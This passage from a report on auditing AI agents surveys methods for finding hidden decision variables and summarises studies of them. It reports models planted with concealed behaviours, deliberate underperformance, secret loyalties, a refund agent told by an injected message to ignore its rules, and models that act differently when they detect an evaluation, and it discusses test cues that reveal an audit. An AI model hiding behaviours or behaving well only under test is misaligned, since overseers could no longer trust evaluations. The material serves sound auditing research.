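Benac and colleagues developed the method for cases like their example of the doctors, whose decisions look wrong a quarter of the time because the dataset omits blood pressure. The method assumes the doctors are competent and finds the smallest addition to each patient's record that would make every treatment look right. The records of patients who received treatment B, the usual choice, need little added because the inferred reward already favours B. For patients who received A, the method has to add something that makes A the better choice, but it does not identify that something as blood pressure.

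Formally, each run n gets an adjustment zₙ, and the method looks for the reward and the adjustments that

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ ‖aₙₜ − π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ and aₙₜ are the recorded facts and the action at step t of run n, π* is the best policy under the inferred reward, and ζ is the mismatch the analyst will accept. If every adjustment is zero, the method is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. An adjustment could match every action perfectly by spelling out the run's whole sequence of actions, but the method looks for a much smaller one.

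The size of an adjustment has to mean something. If the method could also choose a weight by which to multiply zₙ, it could double the weight and halve zₙ without changing any prediction, and so make the adjustments as small as it liked. Benac and colleagues prevent this by adding the adjustment directly to the reward:

rₙ(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙₖₐ

Each μₖ is a point in the space of recorded facts, and κ equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. Each number zₙₖₐ therefore raises or lowers the reward for one action in one neighbourhood of similar situations. The size of an adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers, counted once per run however many decisions the adjustment affects. Large values in a neighbourhood indicate that the recorded facts do not fully explain what the agent did there.

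The fitting has two phases:

1. Set every adjustment to zero, and fit the reward and the action values to the recorded facts alone.
2. Freeze that reward and fit the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. A second penalty keeps the action values of an unadjusted run close to those from the first phase, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments.

### Results in simulations and intensive care

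Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that move around a square. In the simplest task, the agent goes to the centre and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden fact that stays fixed during the run. Two harder tasks each have two turns. In one, a single hidden fact determines both turns, and in the other, a different hidden fact determines each turn.

The second test used a simulated brain tumour, with a monthly decision, for 30 months, about whether to give chemotherapy. The third used real records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure, in which clinicians chose a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, both or neither. In these two tests, the researchers hid different parts of the record from the method.

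| Test | What the method could see | Actions matched without adjustments | With adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two turns, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two turns, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour | Month and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
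| Tumour | Month | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

For the first three tasks, the percentages cover only the places where the agent has to turn. Elsewhere, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning already matched more than 99% of actions.

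The method fits each run's adjustment to that run's own actions, so the high percentages with adjustments are not impressive in themselves. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. They were about the same for one hidden fact whether it affected one turn or two, and more than twice as large for two hidden facts. In the tumour test, they grew as the researchers hid more. In intensive care, adding variables that predict little hardly changed the size, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half.

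The method's adjustments also showed where the model lacked information. With only the month as input, the unadjusted model did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method made large adjustments near those months. In the turning tasks, the adjustments split the runs into two groups when one fact was hidden and four when two were, matching the true combinations.

### If the agent makes mistakes

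The method assumes that the agent nearly always takes the best action given what it knows, so any mistakes count as missing information. The remaining 5.63 in intensive care could reflect things that clinicians saw at the bedside and nobody recorded, or it could reflect errors. The method also assumes that every run has the same reward. If some doctors prefer to treat cautiously, the method will attribute the difference to their patients.

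This is a serious problem for agents that choose partly at random. Even when the flag is in the record, the refund agent escalates 10% of requests from flagged accounts by chance, and the method would make adjustments to account for those escalations. One remedy is to simulate new logs from the model fitted in the first phase, which has no hidden variables, and measure the adjustments the method makes to them. Only larger adjustments on the real logs suggest a hidden variable. If each run contained only one decision, the adjustments would not be larger, because a hidden variable would produce the same logs as random choice.

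Benac and colleagues also warn that the neighbourhoods become hard to fit when the record has many dimensions, as a transcript does, so an auditor would probably have to apply the method to a short summary of each transcript. The method could then identify the kind of request for which the summary is inadequate, and the auditor could read the full transcripts of those requests.

### From a prediction to a name

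A program that predicts decisions well may be using the missing feature, but its predictions don't show what that feature is. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied this problem using judges' decisions about whether to jail people before trial. They had records of more than 51,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.

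The network's predictions explained 3.3% of the variation in judges' decisions. This is a small share because judges are hard to predict, but the features that researchers already knew about explained only 1.6%. Those features included age, sex, race, skin colour and how trustworthy or dominant the face looked, as well as people's guesses about which defendants the judge would jail. The network's predictions therefore depended on something in the faces that was not on the list of known features.

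Ludwig and Mullainathan generated artificial pairs of faces. They started from one realistic face and altered it step by step to change the network's predicted chance of jail, in one case from 13% to 41%, while a second network kept the result looking like a real mug shot. Comparing the faces of jailed and released defendants would not have revealed much, since any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to the decision.

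They showed these pairs to 54 people, who guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail and then learned the answer. At first the guesses were little better than chance, but after 30 pairs about 67% were right. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well groomed the person was. The researchers avoided naming the feature themselves, because they might have read their own ideas into the images. A separate group then rated the real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

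The researchers then repeated the procedure with pairs that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavier face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. They also jailed defendants with heavier faces less often, by 7 points. For comparison, the difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences was 4.8 points.

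Grooming explains about 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions, and grooming together with all the previously known features explains about 24%. Some of the rest is error, but some may come from patterns that people have no word for, and a procedure that relies on people to name features cannot find those.

### Asking a language model for candidates

Text is easier to describe than faces, so a language model can propose the names of features. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole search for features that affect decisions on whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. They sorted the applications into ten groups by similarity, took three from each, and asked a language model what in these 30 applications might affect a decision. The model also wrote instructions for adding each suggested feature to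 an application and for removing it.

They then gave seven models both versions of up to 2,500 applications. Using only the pairs in which the decision changed, they tested whether it changed more often in one direction than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold when there were more features to test. They dropped any feature that the model often cited in its written reasoning, because they were looking for unacknowledged influences, but an auditor who wants to find all the state variables would keep those features.

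The search recovered some influences that earlier researchers had found by hand. For example, five of the seven models interviewed women more often than men with the same résumé, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. It also found influences that the earlier work had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, though the job did not require Spanish. Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applicants with good English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4.

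To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour or penalise certain features. The method detected 34 of these 40 biases and missed the other six because it wrongly classified them as acknowledged by the model.

The method cannot find a feature that nobody proposes. The proposing model saw the applications but not the decisions, so it could suggest only what seemed likely to matter. It would have been very unlikely to suggest the random identifiers that determined GPT-6 Sol's choices in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. A model that compared the requests sent to human review with the others might have had a better chance of finding them. If the identifiers were in hexadecimal, for instance, all those in the lowest 1% would begin with 00, 01 or 02.

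In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used contrasts of this kind to find out how changing a model affects its behaviour. They gave the original and the changed model the same prompts, showed a language model about 20 pairs of responses, and asked it to describe a difference. An auditor could similarly show a language model requests that an agent approved alongside similar ones that it escalated, and ask it to describe a difference.

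### Why candidates need fresh data

A candidate feature always fits the cases that suggested it, sometimes only by coincidence, like the words in the earlier example that happened to predict all ten decisions. Testing it on new cases exposes most coincidences. Each of those words has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also predicting the next ten decisions.

Pope and colleagues therefore tested each candidate on responses to new prompts. A second language model received the candidate and one response, with no label showing which model had written it, and scored how well the response matched the description. In one test, on a model whose stored facts the researchers had edited, an average of only 41 of 135 candidates passed. The others may still have been true, because a real difference can fail the test if it is small, but an auditor who reported all 135 would have had no support for most of them.

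*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) separates two things such a test can measure: how often the described behaviour appears in new responses and, when it does appear, how often it is in the model that the candidate names. A candidate can be right every time it applies but apply to only one response in a hundred.

Fresh test data also becomes less reliable with reuse, because researchers who try many analyses on it will eventually find one that fits by luck. Ludwig and Mullainathan left 19,009 cases unused until a journal had accepted their paper, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results.

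Testing on fresh data of the same kind rules out coincidental correlations but not proxies, such as region in the refund log. To rule out a proxy, the auditor has to change the feature and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### What behavioural audits have found

In ordinary audits nobody knows the right answer, so researchers measure success by planting behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models further, in one of two ways, to stop them admitting it.

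The auditor was itself an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
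| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, though they need more control over the prompt's format than an ordinary chat service gives. The techniques made no difference until a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. On its own, the auditing agent used the techniques badly, and in two thirds of the runs where it could give the audited model raw text to continue, it never did. The batches of prompts probably helped because a behaviour that depends on a feature of the input appears only if a prompt contains that feature.

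Tools that read or alter the model's internal activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but their output was often noisy, and the agent had to turn it into a guess about behaviour. The agent sometimes misinterpreted plain text too. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery and missed the state variable, which was the length of the conversation.

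One case closely resembles the search for an unlisted feature. Some models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who never mentions an employer cannot see this difference, and the auditing agent rarely found it by chatting with the models. When the agent had the models write the user's messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated staff of different companies. With the tool for generating user messages, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

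The averages combine very different results. When models that had learned from documents were given raw text to continue, more than 80% of runs succeeded. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against admissions, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The test also allowed ten guesses, which makes it easier than a real audit, where somebody would have to check all ten.

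Other audits have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which auditors who could see only inputs and outputs could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors detected nothing until they knew whom the model favoured, and even then they detected little.

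### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours are in some ways easier to find than habits that emerge by accident during training. A model that has learned from documents describing its planted behaviour can repeat them, which probably explains much of the best tool's success. A model with an accidental habit has no such description to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, whereas natural behaviours may be more diffuse.

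Planted behaviours can also be described in words, because someone had to write them down to plant them. GPT-6 Sol's rule about identifiers can be stated in a sentence, but an auditor would not think of it. Some of what the network detected in the mug shots may be impossible to put into words.

In other ways, AuditBench's planted quirks are harder to find than natural ones. Models have not been trained to conceal most natural quirks, so an auditor who happened to ask the right question might get a truthful answer. AuditBench's results may also understate what the auditing agent found, because Llama 3.3 had quirks before the researchers added any, and a correct guess about one of those counted as a failure. The agent was also a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

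Strong effects are also easier to find than weak ones. Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas, each by adding an instruction to the prompt, and their method recovered every persona in all four runs. With a typical candidate, the judging model ranked a response from the changed model above one from the original 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For two real changes, the edited facts and some training in step-by-step reasoning, the averages were between 63% and 74%. Natural effects of that size need more data to detect, and nobody can calculate what share of them the method found, because there is no complete list of what the changes did.

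## What does an auditor gain by changing the variables directly?

Once an auditor has a candidate feature, the surest way to test it is to change it and see what the agent does. This is much easier with an AI agent than with a person. Rust could not ask Harold Zurcher to judge the same bus at two different mileages with no memory of his first judgment. An auditor can save an AI agent's exact input just before a decision, change one fact and run the agent from that point as often as necessary.

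Such a test applies the definition of a state variable almost literally. The auditor runs the same refund request repeatedly with the flag on and with it off. The approval rates will approach 90% and 30%, and about a dozen runs of each version are usually enough to reveal the difference. But this shows only how the agent treats that request. To learn about requests in general, the auditor can change many of them at random.

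### Randomising the region and the flag

Suppose the auditor reruns every request in the log of 10,000 sessions after choosing its region by coin toss, and leaves everything else alone. About half the requests that now say "north" came from the south, so customers in both groups are equally likely to have the flag. In a second experiment, the auditor restores the true regions and sets the flag by coin toss. The expected results are:

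| What the auditor randomises | Groups compared | Approvals in the first group | Approvals in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North and south | 3,900 of 5,000 (78%) | 2,100 of 5,000 (42%) |
| Region | North and south | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) |
| Flag | On and off | 4,500 of 5,000 (90%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) |

The first experiment works even if the auditor has never heard of the flag. Let u stand for everything about a request other than Z, the variable under test. If the auditor assigns Z at random, u has the same distribution at every value of Z, so

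P(a | do(Z = z)) = Σᵤ π(a | z, u) P(u)

where do(Z = z) means that the auditor set Z to z. In the log, the weights are P(u | z) instead, which is why region seemed to matter. The equation contains no rewards, beliefs or plans, so the method works even for an agent with no coherent goal.

Because this rate is an average, it can still hide an effect. The agent in the earlier example approves 90% of requests from flagged northerners and unflagged southerners, and 30% of the rest. Randomising region alone gives a 60% approval rate in both regions, because the effect on flagged customers cancels the effect on unflagged ones. To detect the effect of region, the auditor would have to look at flagged and unflagged customers separately.

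### Varying many features at once

In a factorial design, the auditor varies several features independently in the same set of runs. With twenty yes-or-no features, getting enough data on every combination would take about 1.65 billion decisions in total, as we saw. But if the auditor sets each feature by coin toss, about 3,140 runs are enough to detect a 5-point average effect of any one of them, because every run provides information about all twenty. Detecting an interaction, such as one feature's effect being 5 points larger when another is present, takes about four times as many runs.

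Market researchers use a version called a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between products with randomly assigned attributes. The usual result is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed:

Σ_w [P(chosen | z, w) − P(chosen | z′, w)] p(w)

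Here w is a combination of the other attributes and p(w) is how often it occurs in the experiment, so the result depends on the mix of cases the researcher tests. For the agent just described, changing the region from south to north raises approval by 60 points with the flag on and lowers it by 60 with the flag off. If half the test customers have the flag, the average effect is zero. If 80% have it, the effect is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 60 = 36 points.

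Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, ran a conjoint experiment on twelve language models, mostly small or older ones. Each model had to recommend one of five invented hotels to a traveller. The researchers independently randomised seven attributes of each hotel and its place in the list, and gave each model 3,024 of these choices. With five hotels, random choice would give each one a 20% chance. The average effects across all the models included:

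| Change | Effect on the chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points |
| Price of $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 points |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 points |
| More reviews | +8.3 points |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 points |

These effects would have been harder to separate in data from real recommendations, because hotels with good ratings also differ in price, quality and advertising. The researchers did not find an effect of management responses, and in a further test they found that the average effect was smaller than 1.5 points in either direction.

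The effects varied by traveller and by model, which the averages don't show. The penalty for belonging to a chain disappeared when the user was a business traveller. Being first in the list was worth about $12 a night on average, but for one model the advantage was about ten times as large. An auditor of a particular agent therefore needs results for that agent.

In a similar experiment, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had three models shop on a mock website. Each page showed eight products with randomised positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product and fitted a logit formula to the choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to a product's score in the formula, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06 = 2.9. This would raise a 10%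 chance of being chosen to 24%. The same tag would raise that 10% chance to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" tag would lower it to 8–9% with all three models.

The models also favoured certain positions on the page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. The exact percentages depend on the logit formula, but random assignment alone is enough to show that an agent responds to a tag.

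### Direct and total effects

When an agent takes several steps, changing an input can affect a later decision through an earlier one. Suppose an agent looks up the customer's account history for 20% of northern requests and 80% of southern ones. It then approves 50% of the requests it looked up and 90% of the others, whatever the region. Its approval rates are

North: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

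South: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Region has a total effect of 24 points on approval. To measure it, the auditor changes the region at the start and lets the agent run to the end. The direct effect on approval is zero. To measure that, the auditor changes the region only in the input to the last decision and keeps the rest of the transcript fixed, including any account history. Region is still a state variable of this agent, because it directly affects the decision to look up the account. An auditor who tested only the final decision would miss this.

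An auditor can also randomise the agent's own past actions, which is another way to distinguish the refund agent from the agent that has no flag and responds to its own earlier decisions. The auditor tosses a coin to choose the first decision of each northern session and writes it into the transcript. The refund agent will approve 78% of second requests whichever decision was written, because the coin toss is independent of the flag. The other agent's approval rate will depend on the written decision.

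*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studies indirect effects in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It needed that passage to make its second search, for her name, which found the answer.

For 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted one document at a time from those the agent had read and reran the agent from that point. They scored each of the 23,322 deletions by whether the answer got worse, the next search found less relevant evidence or the agent took more turns. They also measured how much each document helped a separate reader who saw only that document and the question. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the documents helped the agent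 but not the reader. However, only 3.3% helped the reader, so the 36% figure adds little to the correlation result. The study also used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Rerunning a step redraws everything after it

Developers often want to know which step of a particular run caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so blaming it would be a mistake.

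Shah's software saves the agent's state at each step and can change the run in five ways:

- draw the agent's action again
- force a particular action
- replace the result of a tool call
- edit the history
- switch to another model

The agent then continues from that point many times, which gives a distribution of outcomes. But in each run, the agent also makes its random choices again at every later step. If the third step is decisive, rerunning from an irrelevant first step will often change the outcome, because the third step may go differently. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step whose redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, because the outcome is settled after that step.

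Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the agent issues a wrong refund only if it misreads the order and skips a check, and each mistake happens 30% of the time. If the auditor redraws one step and keeps the other mistake, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.70. The drops for the two steps add up to 1.4, but redrawing both lowers the chance of failure by only 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages each step's contribution when the other mistake is kept (0.70) and when the other step is redrawn (0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21). Each step then gets (0.70 + 0.21)/2 = 0.455. In a simulated failure of this kind, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that caused the failure and about zero for a third, irrelevant step.

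Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proposes a different remedy for the redrawing problem, which is to reuse the random numbers from the original run at every later step. A change that makes no difference then leaves the rest of the run exactly as it was. Mahale illustrates this with a run of four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1:

1. An irrelevant coin toss.
2. A search, which returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
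3. Another irrelevant coin toss.
4. An action that copies the search result 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time.

The outcome is the average of the second and fourth results. In the recorded run, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The first three columns of effects below are Mahale's. The last column compares redrawing a step with control reruns, which keep that step's result and redraw only the later results.

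| Redrawn step | New random numbers, compared with the recorded run | Same random numbers | Direct effect, with later steps fixed | New random numbers, compared with control reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin toss | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Second coin toss | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first column of effects, an irrelevant coin toss looks exactly as important as the search. Reusing the random numbers fixes this, but it can hide a step that matters. In 10% of runs, the action is the opposite of the search result, and it will be the opposite again whenever the auditor reuses the random numbers. Changing the search result from 1 to 0 in these runs changes the action from 0 to 1, and the outcome stays at 0.5, so the measured effect is zero even though the search has a direct effect of 0.25. Control reruns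 would still detect the search in these runs, but they measure the usual effect of its result rather than its effect in that particular run.

Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 simulated runs, and it picked the action in all of them. The method that reuses random numbers found that the search had the largest effect in 52 of those runs. Mahale says the results differ because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled, while the other method finds whose choice made the difference. An auditor looking for state variables can avoid this dispute by testing each decision separately while holding the preceding transcript fixed.

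Reusing random numbers is also hard in practice. Once two transcripts differ, the model may give different probabilities to the next token. If d is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, the best way of linking the two draws makes them agree with probability 1 − d, or 82% at d = 0.18. In a test with 32 possible tokens, reusing the random number made them agree 41% of the time. The best method requires the model's probabilities for both versions, which an outside auditor may not have.

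Outputs can still vary between runs at temperature zero. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs, because the servers' calculations varied with how many requests they were handling. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues relied on temperature zero, and deleting a document slightly improved the final answer on average. Some documents may therefore have seemed to help only because of chance differences between runs. Reruns with nothing deleted would show how many.

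### Inferring the reward from two environments

Experiments can also help with the harder problem of finding out what an agent is trying to achieve. Many rewards produce the same policy in any one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ enough and the agent has the same reward in both.

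To see what "sufficiently different" means, recall that rewards with the same policy differ by a term built from a function of the state. Let w be such a function in the first environment and w̃ one in the second. The same change to the reward goes unnoticed in both environments if

w(s) − β E[w(s′) | s, a] = w̃(s) − β̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′) | s, a]

for every state s and action a, where β̃ and Ẽ are the discount factor and the expected value in the second environment. The environments are different enough if this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. This is equivalent to the rank condition that Rolland and colleagues later proved, which is easier to check.

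For example, by observing the refund agent in a second environment, the auditor can rule out the false reward that gave it a bonus for its first escalation. That reward fitted the log when there was a 90% chance of another request, but it predicts the wrong approval rate when the chance is 50%.

This experiment leaves four unknown constants, one for each combination of flag and region. The agent cannot choose its customers, so both variables are exogenous, like the weather in the earlier example. Rolland and colleagues show that adding a different constant to the rewards at each value of such a variable does not change the policy, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

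Rolland and colleagues also simulated agents moving around a grid while wind pushed them. As in their simulation of firms, they could predict behaviour without identifying the reward. Data from four agents facing different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under other patterns.

Identification in theory may also be of little use if the two environments are nearly alike, because small errors in the estimated policies can then cause large errors in the reward. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the rank condition appear to hold when it does not. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. The matrix's second-smallest singular value, which is zero when the condition fails, must exceed

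ε √(2|A|) max(β₁, β₂)

where ε bounds the error in the transition matrices, |A| is the number of actions, and β₁ and β₂ are the discount factors. With two actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the value must be more than 1.8ε.

These results assume that the agent plans ahead, understands each environment and chooses according to the softmax formula. A language model told to expect fewer requests might ignore the information, and the auditor would then infer the wrong reward. Randomising a variable to see whether the agent uses it requires none of these assumptions.

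### Where experiments can go wrong

An auditor can only randomise features they have thought of. The experiment on region correctly shows that region does not matter, but it does not reveal the flag.

One edit to a text can also change several features. In the hotel experiment, eco-certification appeared as an extra line in the hotel's description, so some of its effect might have come from the added length. Length probably explains little of the effect, because the line about management responses also lengthened the description and had almost no effect. Auditors can deliberately add neutral lines like this for comparison.

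An edit may also change too little. If the auditor changes a customer's region but leaves the postcode, the agent may still work out the true region, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the agent ignores region. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a web-browsing agent that chooses from a list of possible actions. In half of the steps where the agent chose a valid action, it had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

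The same researchers tried to make the agent invent an unavailable action by removing its chosen action from the list. This worked in only 38% of cases. The edited and original runs also diverged so much that the researchers could not compare them after a single step. For longer runs, an auditor may have to compare average outcomes over many reruns, which requires a safe copy of the agent's tools. Shah used simulated tools because rerunning a real refund agent 100 times could pay the same customer 100 times.

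Random combinations can create situations that the agent would never meet, such as a ten-year-old account at a shop that opened last year. The agent's response would still be part of its policy, but it might not show much about how the agent handles ordinary requests. The agent might also infer from an odd input that it is being tested. Allouah and colleagues tried to limit this problem by making their changes to prices, ratings and review counts large enough to affect choices but small enough to leave the products recognisable.

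The results may not extend far beyond the tested cases. Every hotel in the experiment by Baig and colleagues had four stars, stood near the city centre and cost between $129 and $249 a night. The models also chose from a fixed list, so the experiment does not show which hotels they would have found by searching. Results can also change when a model is updated. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release favoured the top row.

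## Can tests show what an agent does when it is not being tested?

An auditor can set almost any variable in an experiment, but not whether the agent is being tested, because every experiment is a test. Let T equal 1 when someone is testing the agent and 0 when it is doing ordinary work. T is 1 throughout the audit data, so the data can't distinguish an agent that behaves differently outside tests from one that doesn't.

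Suppose the auditor is looking for a harmful action, such as sending a refund to the wrong person's account. If tests make up a share q of all the agent's decisions, then

P(harm) = q P(harm | T = 1) + (1 − q) P(harm | T = 0)

Tests measure P(harm | T = 1), the rate of harm when the agent is being tested, but P(harm | T = 0), the rate when it is not, could be anything from 0 to 1. If tests are 1% of the agent's decisions and it does no harm in any of them, its overall rate of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. Even if tests were 10% of decisions, the upper limit would be 90%.

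Few people would expect an agent to do harm at every opportunity outside tests, but ruling this out takes an assumption that the auditor cannot check with test data. For example, if the auditor assumes that the harmful rate is at most 2 percentage points higher outside tests, the overall rate is at most 0.99 × 2% = 1.98%.

### Cues that a test is under way

An agent can respond to T only through its input, which may contain cues such as an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy set of files. If an ordinary request and a test request give the agent exactly the same input, its action probabilities must be the same for both.

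The auditor can cover more of the agent's ordinary requests by making the tests more realistic. For example, if every test customer has an email address ending in "example.com", the auditor can substitute realistic addresses and see whether the agent's decisions change. Suppose that, after such improvements, 70% of ordinary requests match a test request in every respect that affects the agent, and that the agent never does harm in those tests. Harm is then possible only in the other 30% of ordinary requests, so the upper limit on the rate of harm falls from 99% to 0.99 × 30% = 29.7%.

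As in any experiment, the auditor may overlook a cue. The agent might do harm only when the address looks real and the order numbers are not consecutive. If the test orders are always numbered consecutively, changing the addresses will not change the agent's behaviour, and the auditor will overestimate how many ordinary requests the tests match.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent evaluation-aware if its policy depends on any cue, even an unreliable one, about whether it is being tested. The agent does not have to be scheming. It may have learned to behave well on prompts that resemble benchmarks. Santos-Grueiro proves that if agents can be evaluation-aware, good behaviour in a finite set of tests narrows the possibilities only to a class of policies that behave alike in those tests. To show that such policies exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary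 fine-tuning to produce a version of Llama-3.2-3B that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the signal was implicit.

Testers can remove cues without listing them by building tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI runs the new model on real conversations with identifying details removed. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also compares test runs with records of real use, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. Suspicion caused by the task does not make a test unrepresentative, because the same task would probably make the model suspicious in real use too.

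Removing cues that reveal a test would not expose an agent that misbehaves only when it is sure it is not being tested. The auditor would have to supply convincing evidence of real use, which may be much harder. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) suggest making real use look more like a test instead. This is only a proposal so far, but in terms of the bound, it would increase the share of ordinary requests that match tested ones.

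### How often models suspect a test

Current models often raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and published some of its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

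Other tests have produced lower figures. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced the thought in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never voicing it to nearly the American rate within a few months. These percentages depend heavily on the test, so they can't be used to rank models.

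The rate may also fall only because a model suspects tests without writing it down. Anthropic looks for unspoken suspicion by examining its models' internal activity, which an auditor working from behaviour alone cannot do. Investigators using this method found signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a choice it made, in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

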